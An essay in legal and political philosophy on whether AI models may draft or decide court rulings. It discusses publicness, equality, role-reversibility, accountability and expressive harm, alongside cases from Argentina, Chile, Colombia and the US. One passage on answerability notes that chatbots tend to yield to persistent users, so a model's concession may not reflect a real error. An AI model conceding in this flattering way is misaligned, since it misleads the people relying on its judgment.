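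The three conditions look easier for an AI court to meet than Dorfman and Harel suggest. Public rules and citizens' panels of the kind Abiri proposes, with appeals to human judges, would do much to meet them. The community of practice is a harder requirement. A model learns from thousands of past rulings, but it does not join the arguments through which judges change their minds about what "good cause" means. If lawyers and scholars severely criticised its reading of the phrase, it would keep applying that reading until somebody retrained it or changed its instructions. Human judges can be stubborn too, so the difference may be one of degree. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) treats the matter partly as one of degree. It examines how far machine learning compromises the public character of official decisions, as well as whether such decisions can be truly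 public at all.

### Can anyone speak for everyone?

Alexander Volokh doubts that officials can represent citizens closely enough for the theory to work. He says that if a friend thinks hard about his tastes and buys him a present, the friend has still bought it *for* him, and he is the author of the choice only if he would have chosen exactly that present. Representing a whole population is harder because its members disagree. The tenant and her landlord probably want different things from the housing statute, and a judge cannot reason from both outlooks at once.

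Dorfman and Harel reply that a government only has to be sufficiently representative overall, and need not reflect everyone's view on each decision. People who disagree about evictions may still agree about the procedure for settling disputes over them. This reply is sensible, since no government could meet a stricter standard, but it makes machines harder to exclude. If a judge whom the tenant has never met can speak for her because the system is representative enough overall, a defender of version D will ask why an AI set up by the same system cannot.

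Volokh also points out that Dorfman and Harel's main examples of tasks that only the state can perform are punishment and war, and that their book has no account of ordinary adjudication. An eviction doesn't condemn anyone, but the court is still using a power that private people lack, because the landlord may not throw the tenant out himself. So it seems reasonable to extend the argument from criminal to civil courts. But the extension is difficult because politicians may not tell a judge how to decide a case, so judges fail the requirement of openness to political guidance unless the legislature's power to rewrite statutes satisfies it. If it does, an AI judge satisfies the requirement too.

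### An arbitrator, a jury and a clerk

If the tenant's lease had sent disputes to a private arbitrator, he would decide for the two parties without claiming to speak for the public, and courts would usually enforce his decision. Dorfman and Harel can accept this, because they let private people create duties for one another by contract and treat consent as a source of authority outside politics. The parties could also consent to an AI arbitrator. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) recommends automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap.

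But a tenant's consent means little if every landlord in town uses the same lease. Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, argue that handing tasks to private bodies cuts the link between citizens and decisions, and that comparing the quality of public and private services overlooks this loss. A single arbitration does little damage, but if private AI arbitrators decided nearly all evictions, the public would lose its say over what "good cause" means without ever having voted to give it up. The last heading of the Judge.AI paper is "Towards the Arbitration State", which is roughly what Dorfman and Harel fear.

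Juries are a harder test of Dorfman and Harel's conditions. Jurors are private people who serve for one trial, form no lasting practice with other juries and apply their own idea of what is reasonable. As Volokh observes, a politician who tried to guide them would be guilty of jury tampering. Juries usually give no reasons, so they are less transparent than a chatbot. By Dorfman and Harel's conditions a jury's verdict is barely public, yet people in countries with juries commonly see it as the public's own judgment, probably because jurors are members of the public. A membership requirement would count against an AI judge, as the deference requirement does, but for a different reason. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base an argument on a similar idea.

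Suppose a housing official applies a rule that excuses late rent only when the tenant gives notice within thirty days. He checks the dates and rejects everyone who missed the deadline. His decisions should count as public, since he is about as deferential as an official can be and politicians can change the rule whenever they like. A simple program could check the dates just as well. A rejection probably does not stop being public when the program takes over, because the public made the real choice when it adopted the deadline. Unlike the program, the official can report that the deadline hurts people in hospital, so he participates in the practice in a way the program does not. That is a good reason to have officials watch the results, but little reason to have one check every date.

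So the argument is weak where a rule leaves nothing to decide and strongest where the law leaves most to judgment, as "good cause" does. Even there, Dorfman and Harel allow an exception that could permit an AI judge. They accept that a state may set up an election committee that politicians cannot direct, because political control sometimes damages the public interest or because the task needs expertise. Volokh objects that this exception has no clear limit. A legislature could say that an AI has the necessary expertise, that politicians cannot pressure it and that the polity has openly chosen it.

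Dorfman and Harel might answer that the committee's members are still trying to serve the public, whereas a language model isn't trying to serve anyone. Whether that matters depends on what deference is. In a passage that Volokh quotes, they describe it as a "willingness" to put the citizens' judgments in place of one's own, and as letting the citizens' features have "a controlling influence" on one's deliberations. A model may have no willingness, but developers could in principle let the public's views control its output, perhaps more tightly than those views control any judge. Dorfman and Harel's argument excludes AI in principle only if the official's attitude matters in itself, which they would have to defend separately.

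On their argument as it stands, a human public official must decide a ruling wherever the law leaves room for judgment, but she need not draft it, since she can adopt someone else's words as the result of her own deference. Version B therefore passes. Version C fails because the judge has not considered the case from any perspective, her own or the public's. Volokh notes that a corrupt government agency could count as "private" under Dorfman and Harel's definition, and by the same reasoning the ruling in C is a private decision with an official's signature. Version D also fails, since a state that authorises an AI is in much the same position as a state that hires a prison company, but the exception for independent bodies makes this verdict less secure than the others.

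### Does the tenant have a superior?

Dorfman and Harel want citizens to author decisions so that nobody ranks above them. The political philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff treat the ranking itself as the basic problem. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, that is, against standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. He thinks these claims explain the value of democracy and the rule of law, and the objections to corruption and paternalism, better than appeals to freedom or fair shares do. Sharp (2023), reviewing the book, describes these claims as a distinct moral consideration that does not reduce to being better off, having one's rights respected or being free from domination. A servant whose generous master never interferes with him may have little to complain of except that he ranks below his master.

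A judge has alarming power over the tenant. On an account like Kolodny's, several things keep the tenant from being the judge's inferior. The judge holds that power through an office and has to apply the same law to everyone. Outside the courtroom, she can be sued like anyone else, and her vote counts no more than the tenant's.

Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* explains why such arrangements could create a duty to obey. He begins with relationships between equals. If one of two friends always gets his way because he is richer or more ruthless, they are no longer friends as equals, and Viehoff calls this subjection. Citizens also need common rules, and equal votes stop anyone's greater power from settling them. Someone who disobeys the result because she disagrees with it gives her own judgment more weight than everyone else's. Viehoff insists that equality has to be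 the source of the duty. Someone who thinks that democracy treats people as equals, but that they should obey it only because disorder would be worse, has not yet shown that equality gives anyone a reason to obey.

If this account is right, the tenant has a complaint against an AI judge only if it subjects her to someone's superior power. The AI might itself be her superior, be a tool of the judge, or hide the power of whoever controls it.

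An AI that writes a ruling may not be the tenant's superior. A flood can destroy her home without being her social superior, because a flood is nobody. If a language model is nobody too, version D places one fewer superior over the tenant than version A does, and she and the landlord are equals before the model. People who want a government of laws rather than of men might prefer D for this reason. That would change if an AI had a will of its own, because the tenant would be under a ruler that never goes back to being an ordinary citizen.

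In version B, the AI is a tool. If the judge makes the decision in her official role, using software to word it doesn't change her power over the tenant.

The main danger is that the system can hide who holds power. If a handful of the developer's employees can make the model stricter about hospital stays, they have more power over evictions than any voter or single judge. They hold no public office, and the tenant doesn't know who they are. She sees an impersonal system that treats everyone alike, and so may the legislators who adopted it. On Viehoff's account, this is wrong because some people's greater power shapes the terms on which everyone else lives. It would still be wrong if the employees had excellent judgment, just as the friend who always gets his way is a problem even when he chooses good restaurants.

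The strictness might also come from the training data without anyone choosing it. In *Replies*, Kolodny responds to a related criticism from Elena Icardi, who thinks his account misses objectionable inequalities of power in which there is no "identifiable superior individual". She prefers Dorothea Gädeke's theory of systemic domination. Kolodny answers that Gädeke's theory is really about inferiority, an unequal status in a social hierarchy, and so supports his own view. If he is right, an AI court could wrong the tenant without anyone behind it giving orders. For instance, a legislature might send evictions to an AI and keep human judges for disputes between companies. Tenants could reasonably conclude that the state ranked them lower, even if the AI made fewer mistakes. Sending both kinds of case to the same court would remove that complaint.

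The foundations of this approach are disputed. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* distinguishes accounts that draw an analogy with valuable personal relationships, such as Viehoff's, from accounts that rest on a basic judgment that unequal power is objectionable, which are closer to Kolodny's. It argues that neither kind succeeds on its own. The analogy is a stretch in the tenant's case, since she and most of her fellow citizens will never meet. But both kinds of account would lead us to ask who controls an AI court's model and whether the people it judges have an equal share in that control.

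A ruling therefore doesn't need a human to draft it, and perhaps doesn't need one to decide it. But people do have to authorise the system, as equals, and keep control of it afterwards. A single vote to adopt an AI would not be enough if its developer could then change how it reads the law. Version B passes this test. Version C fails because the judge appears to exercise power that she has let pass to people nobody appointed. Version D passes if the public controls the model's rules and the same court hears everyone's disputes, but fails if a company is really in control. Whoever controls the model may also need to answer for particular rulings, but that is a separate requirement.

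### A judge who could stand in the dock

Even if she had equal control over the system, the tenant might say that her judge should be someone like her. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) use the term role-reversibility for the idea that a person should be judged by someone who is vulnerable to judgment in turn. A juror who convicts a man of fraud knows that she may one day be on trial herself, in front of people like him. This gives judging what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and makes it a form of self-rule.

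The connection with self-rule offers an answer to Rousseau's worry about a people voting on one particular man's fate. If his judges could end up in his place, they are also setting terms for themselves, at least indirectly, because others may treat them as they treated him. Two citizens who take turns judging each other have more reason to regard the results as their shared law than they would if only one of them ever judged.

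Brennan-Marquez and Henderson develop the idea through criminal juries. They think it explains some of a jury's central features and is one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim it is why juries first arose. The idea would explain, for example, why ordinary people can make a good jury without having legal training or answering to politicians. An AI fails the test however well it judges, because it will never face prison or eviction.

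How vulnerable a judge has to be is unclear. If the law only has to apply to her, almost every judge qualifies, including a wealthy one with a permanent post who will never fall behind on rent. If she must face a realistic risk of being in the same position, many judges fail in eviction cases, and a tenant might do better with a jury of other tenants, though the landlord would then object. Immigration cases are a problem on either reading, because a judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner deported without ever facing deportation herself. Unless every such order is illegitimate, either role-reversibility is only one consideration among others, or being human is enough to satisfy it.

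Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in the later paper *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, give a reason for wanting a vulnerable judge. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and they place this idea in a tradition running from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They say that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. An AI can set the law aside for the sake of justice, as Katz and Zamir's models did on request, so the claim must be that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who might need mercy too. The tenant receives no mercy in any of the four versions, but in A and B her judge could have shown it. Defenders of D will wonder how much that possibility is worth to her once she has lost, and the answer depends partly on what a ruling expresses about the person being judged.

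Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges may achieve without it. He concedes that a democracy needs role-reversibility as long as human beings do the judging, but thinks it may not need it once they stop. More generally, he argues that formal and substantive ideals that have always gone together can stop doing so when a technology changes the circumstances, so people have to examine each separately.

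If one child cuts a cake, letting the other choose the first slice gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly. A machine that doesn't eat cake needs no such rule. Similarly, a judge might be careless or harsh with tenants if she could never be in their position, and the risk of changing places with them restrains her. An AI has no class or comfortable home to protect. If the aim of role-reversibility is to prevent one group from making harsh rules for another, an AI could achieve it without being vulnerable to anything.

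The people who choose and adjust the AI, however, have homes and interests. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply works better if role-reversibility applies to them instead of the judge, so that legislators who adopt an AI court must bring their own disputes to it. This rule would be stricter than the one for human judges, who need only be subject to the law, not to their own court. It would also deal with the worry that tenants would get a separate, lower class of justice.

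Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply would not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because they think role-reversibility gives a reason to keep some judging human even if machines become better by every measure of usefulness. They value the relation between two people who could change places for itself, not as a way to get fair results. His reply succeeds only against people who value the relation for what it produces, and no test of an AI's rulings could settle this disagreement. He does not advocate AI judges himself. His own objection is about whether their outputs rest on the right kind of reasons, and it does not depend on who could be in the tenant's place.

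Role-reversibility requires a human to decide the case, but not to draft the ruling. In version B, the judge who decides the tenant's case could fall behind on her own rent one day. In version C, a vulnerable person signs the ruling, but the system that decided the case isn't vulnerable to anything. If this relation between judge and judged matters in itself, version D fails however the legislature designs it. If it matters only for its effects, D could pass, provided that the people who set up the court also have to live under its judgments.

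## Accountability: who answers for a ruling

A tenant who has lost her flat may want to know who answers for the ruling, whether or not that person could ever be in her position. A judge who decides the case and writes the ruling herself is responsible for it in three ways. The ruling came from her decision. She can be blamed for any fault in it that she could have avoided. She is also answerable for it, meaning that when other people ask for her reasons, she has to defend them or accept that she was wrong.

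Even without AI, a person can have some of these relations to a ruling without the others. A judge who correctly applies a precedent that a higher court later abandons is the source of her ruling and can defend it, but nobody should blame her. A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread is open to blame although the clerk made the decision, and she cannot defend the ruling until she reads it. A court's press officer may explain a ruling well to journalists without being its source or deserving any blame.

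Judges account for their decisions mainly through their written reasons, which appeal judges then examine. A minister who closes a hospital has to answer questions about it in parliament, but a judge normally says nothing more after she rules, and the rules that protect her independence stop anyone from punishing her for an honest mistake. This makes courts more exposed to AI than most public offices, because a model can write the reasons as well as the decision.

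### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, but a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

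Version D seems to have this gap. Suppose the model wrongly orders a tenant's eviction because it overlooks a hospital letter. No judge took part, no programmer wrote a rule about letters, and the legislators who set up the court never saw the case.

The gap is smaller than it looks, though. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame for doing so, even if they cannot predict which child it will bite. Likewise, if legislators adopt a model they know gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, people can blame them for accepting that error rate, or thank them if judges used to get 200 wrong. But the legislators still cannot explain why the model overlooked this tenant's letter. Human judges also make mistakes for which nobody deserves blame, but a human judge can at least say what she was thinking. Version D mainly lacks someone who can answer for the particular ruling.

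The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator can protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at a height where they had little practice doing so. Much of the blame fell on them.

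A judge could end up in the same position if her court expected her to approve drafts faster than she could check them. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that the administrative courts of Río Negro, in Argentina, produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, and that the judges remain responsible for the final decision. The assistance may have been slight in many cases, but holding the judges responsible for all these rulings is fair only if they had time to read what they signed. If they did not, whoever set the workload deserves some of the blame.

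In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law's safeguards against automated decisions can apply even if a person formally takes the decision, provided that the automated result determines it in practice. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026), an article in a journal of the Córdoba courts in Argentina, describes the judgment. European data protection authorities had earlier said that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. By that standard, version C is an automated decision even though it is signed.

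The two American judges who withdrew flawed opinions in 2025 do not fit Elish's description. Judge Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled on a securities lawsuit. Judge Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, in an order that misquoted the law. Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded explanations. Neals replied that his intern's law school prohibited using AI, and he banned it from his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The federal courts' administrative office told Grassley that judges are accountable for all work they do with AI.

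The office's position seems fair in these two cases, because either judge could have had someone check the quotations before he signed. Blame was shifting from the person in charge down to a student and a clerk, the opposite of the direction that worried Elish. Neals told the public what had gone wrong, but only about four months after the opinion, in a letter to a senator. A litigant whose ruling contains a subtler mistake will probably never get such an explanation.

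### Being able to defend a ruling

Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that defenders of the outcome view leave out answerability, among other things. The paper opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors hurry from one patient to the next and prescribe without explaining anything. The doctor who treats free people learns about the illness from them, teaches them what he can and prescribes nothing until they agree. Plato's speakers conclude that the second doctor's method is far better.

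Tasioulas deliberately makes his argument on terms that favour machines. He considers only appeals, in which the court applies the law to a given set of facts, and he leaves aside democracy, fairness in the individual case and mercy. He asks only whether AI judges would serve the rule of law in a narrow sense, which requires rules to be public, clear and stable, and officials to follow them. An AI ought to do well here, because nobody can bribe it and it does not get tired. Volokh would require nothing more of it, since his contest ignores how a machine reaches its rulings.

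Tasioulas replies that even this narrow ideal concerns the process as well as the result. He asks whether anyone can explain a decision, whether someone is answerable for it, and whether there is reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. He claims that replacing judges with AI may have drawbacks that nobody will find by comparing rulings, though he does not conclude that an AI should never replace a judge.

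Defenders of version D could say that an AI would be more answerable than any judge, because the tenant could question it all night, in her own language, about every line of the ruling, while a judge would not discuss it with her at all. That would be a real improvement, but explaining a ruling is only part of answering for it. If the tenant convinces the model that it misread the hospital's letter, nothing changes unless the court has given the model's replies some legal effect. Chatbots also tend to give way to persistent users, so the concession may be poor evidence of a mistake. The court could let the model reopen cases, but then the landlord would want the same chance to argue with it.

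A judge promises to get cases right, so when she cannot defend a ruling, her colleagues and the public can hold that failure against her. A model makes no such promise, and they can only replace or retrain it. How much this difference matters is debatable, since a wrongly evicted tenant may care far more about getting her flat back than about whether a judge feels embarrassed. It matters more to someone who thinks the state owes her a defence of how it treats her, from a person who believes that defence.

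### Whether the signed reasons must be the real ones

That last condition raises the older question of whether the reasons a judge signs have to be the ones that persuaded her. David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) argues that every other limit on judges' power depends on their honesty, because statutes and precedents cannot restrain a judge who believes one thing about them and writes another. Other scholars think a little concealment does some good. For example, three judges may be able to agree only on a vague sentence, and the public may accept a new rule more easily if the court presents it as an old one.

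Micah Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) argues that judges must give reasons they themselves believe justify the outcome, because otherwise the people subject to a court's power cannot assess whether it is using that power properly. He does not require judges to reveal everything that influenced them, so this duty is easier to meet than full disclosure.

Suppose the judge rules against the tenant partly because the tenant seemed evasive at the hearing. An AI then drafts reasons that mention only the tenant's three months of silence, and the judge reads them and agrees with every word. The judge has broken the rule if it requires judges to give the reasons that moved them, but not if it requires only reasons they believe to be sufficient.

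The stricter rule protects the tenant better, because she cannot appeal against an impression she doesn't know about. But it is nearly impossible to enforce, and judges may not be able to follow it even when they try. People are bad at identifying their own motives, and three judges on a panel can agree on the same written reasons while having different motives.

The looser rule worked tolerably when reasons took effort to write. Re observed that judges sometimes changed their minds because an opinion "would not write". With AI, a judge whose reasons prove wrong can get another set within a minute. A useful test is therefore whether she would reconsider who should win if someone showed her that the signed reasons were wrong. The reasons are hers if she would, even if she then reached the same result on better grounds, but not if she would just order new reasons for the same outcome. She should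 also include any reason she knows was decisive, so a judge who relied on the tenant's evasiveness should write that down.

On 6 October 2026, the Santiago Court of Appeal in Chile signed a decision about an unpaid debt of some $54,573 with the instructions to the AI still in the text. According to La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026), the instructions told the model to act as an appeal judge and write the reasoning part of a ruling. Where they should have named the outcome, they offered both "rejecting" and "granting" in brackets. This may be a reusable template, and the user may have stated the outcome somewhere else. Otherwise, the court asked the model for reasons before telling it which side had won.

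### The copy-and-paste conviction

Courts in Chubut, a province in Argentine Patagonia, have argued about these questions more fully than most, in a burglary case. On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone in the town of Esquel, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat through a window and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The case depended heavily on footage from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer watched it and recognised the defendant and his grey Renault Clio. A forensic expert compared the images with photographs of the man and found a close resemblance, although the images were too poor for a full comparison.

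The defence asked Richeri to exclude the footage and the expert's report. It had seen no formal records of how the police copied the footage, and the report carried a later date than the one announced for the examination. Richeri rejected both objections in part IV of his ruling. He had forgotten to delete a line just above that part: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". At the start of the ruling, he had promised to write plainly so that the accused could follow how he reached his decision and check it.

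The defence appealed on other grounds, but the three appeal judges noticed the line when they turned to Richeri's reasons. On 15 October 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. It relied on Acuerdo 5435/2025, rules on generative AI that the province's highest court had adopted. They allow judges to use AI for drafting and summarising, but require them to check the output, protect personal data and never delegate a decision.

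Each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Carina Estefanía pointed out that Richeri had used AI on a central question, the validity of two essential pieces of evidence, and had disclosed neither the tool nor the instructions he gave it. She thought he had probably failed to protect people's data, since part IV named witnesses, and had probably delegated the decision, which would violate the right to be judged by the judge appointed by law. None of the directives she quoted expressly requires judges to disclose their use of AI, so she derived that duty from the principles of transparency and supervision.

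Martín Zacchino was more cautious. He accepted that Richeri could properly have used a chatbot to tidy his own text, but said nobody could tell whether Richeri had done that or had let the program devise the legal solution. Hernán Dal Verme agreed that this was unknowable. He treated reasons of unknown origin as mere assertion, which Chubut's code of criminal procedure does not accept as reasons. He also asked whether the tool had information about the defendant's earlier convictions, and whether this had affected its answer about the evidence.

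The best evidence that Richeri had not checked the text is in one of Zacchino's footnotes. Part IV refers to the footage as evidence "presented and reproduced" at the trial, but the prosecution never played it. A judge who had sat through the trial and read the text carefully should have caught this, although judges working without AI also misremember trials.

Other evidence favoured Richeri. When he announced his verdict aloud at the end of the trial, before issuing the written reasons, he said that he accepted the disputed evidence. Dal Verme searched the record of that announcement for reasons that might save the ruling and found only the conclusion. Still, the announcement suggests that Richeri had decided the point before the chatbot re-edited part IV, unless he had also consulted the chatbot before the verdict.

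### The reversal

The annulment that made the case well known no longer stands. The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that an appeal concerns the reasons a judge publishes. What she read, whom she talked to and which tools she used belong to her deliberation, which the law keeps secret. Having to account for all of this would threaten her independence. The decision is always attributable to the judge who signs it, and that judge answers for everything in it.

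The court confirmed that the AI rules are binding and that a judge must exercise real, critical control over the tool before ruling. But it held that breaking the rules does not by itself make a ruling void. Under Chubut's code, a court may annul a ruling only if the defect substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Nobody could reconstruct how Richeri had written the ruling, but in the court's view this proved neither. It sent the case back for a new panel of the chamber to decide the defence's original complaints.

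Although the two courts reached different results, both allowed judges to draft with AI and prohibited them from letting it decide, and neither claimed to know what Richeri had done. They disagreed about what makes a ruling a judge's own. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel treated authorship as a fact about how a ruling was produced, which other people must be able to check, so it wanted to know whether Richeri had decided the question and endorsed the reasons. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut treated authorship as a consequence of holding the office and signing the text. It presumed that Richeri had decided the question and endorsed the reasons, and made him answer for the ruling. It said the chamber should simply have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who gave the verdict.

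The highest court's approach has much to recommend it. It treats AI drafts like clerks' drafts, stops losing parties from demanding every judge's notes, and leaves no room for blaming an intern. Appeal judges can also test published reasons without knowing who wrote them. For example, the new panel can correct the false statement about the footage without deciding anything about chatbots.

However, the signature rule gives the same result whether a judge works through every line of a draft or reads none of it. A defendant who suspects that the judge didn't read the draft has to prove that this harmed him, and the best evidence is in the judge's exchange with the chatbot, which the court has declared secret. That secrecy is also odd, because courts keep deliberations secret so that outsiders cannot put pressure on judges, and a judge who uses a commercial chatbot has already shared hers with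 a company.

The chamber's approach has a different weakness. Estefanía admitted that without the leftover line they would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes that searching for traces catches careless judges but not necessarily those who delegate, because the absence of traces shows only that someone tidied up the ruling. The chamber's test could also void a sound ruling merely because nobody knew how the judge had produced it.

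The disagreement is therefore about who should bear the consequences of not knowing. In a criminal case, there is a good argument that the state should, because the prisoner has no access to the evidence and the judge could settle the matter with a short explanation. Neither judgment mentions anyone asking Richeri for an explanation.

As of early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling from the new panel. The chamber had also referred Richeri's use of AI to the highest court for possible discipline. On 19 November the provincial council that oversees judges dismissed a misconduct complaint against him, but this does not clear him over the AI ruling. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) lists other allegations, about selling online courses, posts on social media and a failure to step aside from a case. He was still hearing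 cases in September. *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (Guajardo, 2026) reports that he attached a letter to one ruling explaining it to a child victim.

### A judge who disclosed his chatbot

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which the judge had openly disclosed his use of ChatGPT. The mother of a boy with autism had used a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to ask the courts to exempt him from fees for his therapy. In January 2023 Judge Juan Manuel Padilla García, in Cartagena, ruled in the family's favour. He gave his own argument first, then printed four questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers. He wrote that the tool was not replacing his decision and that he used it to save drafting time, after checking its information. But one of the questions was whether judges should grant claims of this kind.

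The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. According to Giammalva Bonfigli, it asked Padilla to explain himself, and he insisted that he had used ChatGPT only after making up his mind. The court accepted this and found that he had not delegated the decision. It added that a decision would be invalid if no human judge had assessed it, and warned that chatbots can invent rulings and laws.

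Asking the judge was sensible, and nobody seems to have done so in Chubut. Asking whether he decided first is less helpful, because only the judge knows the answer, and any judge who learns the rule can say that she had already decided. The rule is also too strict, since a judge who consults a textbook before deciding has delegated nothing to its author. Richeri might well have passed this test, because his oral verdict is better evidence of timing than Padilla's recollection.

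| Court | What it wanted to know | How a judge who let AI decide could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel | Can anyone trace how the reasons came about? | By deleting the chatbot's leftover line |
| Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut | Do the published reasons hold up? | By signing a good draft |
| Constitutional Court of Colombia | Had the judge already decided when he consulted the AI? | By saying that he had |

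Giammalva Bonfigli thinks courts have focused on the wrong question. He accepts the comparison with human assistants, so he asks whether anyone can verify that the judge exercised critical control over the text. A judge need not have written a passage herself, but she must be able to account for it if asked. He admits that even with human assistants, courts have only indirect signs of this control, such as whether a ruling fits the case file and whether the judge can explain it aloud. But he argues that the rules governing assistants at least make such checks possible, and that no comparable rules cover a judge's private use of a chatbot.

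This standard comes closest to answerability, because it concerns what the judge can do with the reasons, not how they were written. He applies it too confidently to Richeri, though, when he says the leftover line proves that the judge exercised no critical control. It proves only that the judge did not read that line. The judge may have read the rest, although the mistake about the footage makes that less likely.

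Verifying a judge's control over a ruling also requires records or disclosure, and courts disagree about whether to require them. In October 2026 the highest court of La Pampa, another Argentine province, told judges and officials to identify documents prepared with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Seven months earlier, Chubut's highest court had held that a judge need not list in a ruling what she used to reach it.

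### Who answers to the tenant

In version B, the judge answers for the ruling. She decided the outcome, and she can defend the AI's sentences because she checked and agrees with them. She would have to reconsider the eviction if an appeal court showed that those sentences were wrong. It is fair to blame her for a mistake in the draft, provided the court gave her enough time to find it.

In version C, the judge deserves blame, and the highest court in Chubut would rightly refuse to let her shift it to a machine. But her signature provides only someone to blame. She did not make the decision, and if the tenant's lawyer could ask her why illness without notice is not good cause, she would have to read the ruling to find out. She could then defend, perhaps well, a decision she had never thought about. The tenant can still appeal against the published reasons, but they contain no error. The judge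 who evicted her had no reasons of her own for doing so. If the judge had a thousand other drafts to sign that month, the people who run the court should take part of the blame, but that would not give the tenant an answer.

Version D is more honest, since no one pretends to have decided the case. The legislature answers for adopting the system and for its error rate, but a responsibility gap remains for this eviction, because nobody can defend it as their own decision. An official who explained the model's reasoning to the tenant would be in the same position as the press officer.

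A right of appeal to a human judge would close the gap if the judge had to decide the case afresh rather than only check the AI's ruling for obvious mistakes, because she would then be answerable for her own decision. Tenants who chose not to appeal would have little reason to complain that nobody would answer them, as long as an appeal was cheap and the judge had time to hear it. Such appeals might add some errors, as can happen when a judge reviews a better model's drafts, and anyone who values answerability for its own sake has to accept those errors.

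## What a ruling expresses when a person makes it

Suppose the tenant appeals from version D, and a human judge hears her case afresh and rules against her again. She now has someone who can answer for the eviction, but she may still feel insulted that the court first sent her case to a machine, much as people feel slighted when they learn that a friend had an assistant write his condolence letter. She could make this complaint even if the AI made no mistakes, since it rests on the idea that an act can be right or wrong because of the attitude it expresses as well as its effects.

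### Beer bottles on the lawn

In *Expressive Theories of Law*, the philosopher Anderson and the law professor Pildes describe neighbours who casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. You would have the same litter to pick up if a strong wind had knocked over their bin, but the neighbours have also shown that they don't care about your interests. Anderson and Pildes call this an expressive harm, which a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express a negative or inappropriate attitude towards her.

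On their account, people express attitudes through the reasons they act on. A man who stays away from his mother's hospital bed because he has an infectious illness is being considerate. If he stays away to spare himself unpleasantness, he is being callous, although he does the same thing. Avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason to turn off the television, but he is wrong to treat it as a good enough reason to avoid his mother.

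Anderson and Pildes take consequences into account, because caring about people includes caring what happens to them. Their theory therefore conflicts less with the outcome view than it first appears to. A state that knowingly chose a less accurate judge would have to explain how this showed respect for the people it would wrongly evict.

Expressing an attitude does not require having a feeling or wanting an audience. Musicians can play sad music without being sad. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she hopes nobody notices them. So an AI's ruling might express something even if the AI feels nothing, and a tenant might suffer expressive harm even if she never learns how the court produced her ruling.

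Adler (2000) challenged this whole approach in an article with the same main title, *Expressive Theories of Law*. According to Anderson and Pildes, he asks, among other things, how a state can have attitudes at all. They reply with the example of a street where every neighbour dislikes one resident. The neighbours have agreed that their association will ignore personal dislikes, so it invites him to its parties. The association is friendly to him although none of its members is. In the same way, a court can treat the tenant with respect even if her judge strongly dislikes her.

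This reply helps defenders of version D. If an institution can show respect that nobody in it feels, a state might be able to show respect through an AI. Whether it does would depend partly on why it adopted the AI. A legislature that gives eviction cases to an AI because it makes fewer mistakes is like the son with the infectious illness. A legislature that does so because it thinks tenants aren't worth a judge's time is like the son who finds hospitals unpleasant.

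### Condemning a crime

The expressive argument is strongest in criminal sentencing. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from penalties such as parking tickets. Both are unpleasant, but a punishment also expresses resentment and disapproval from the authority that punishes or the people it acts for. A state could lock up a killer for fifteen years the way it might quarantine a patient with a dangerous disease. He would lose as much freedom as if he were being punished, but nobody would have condemned what he did.

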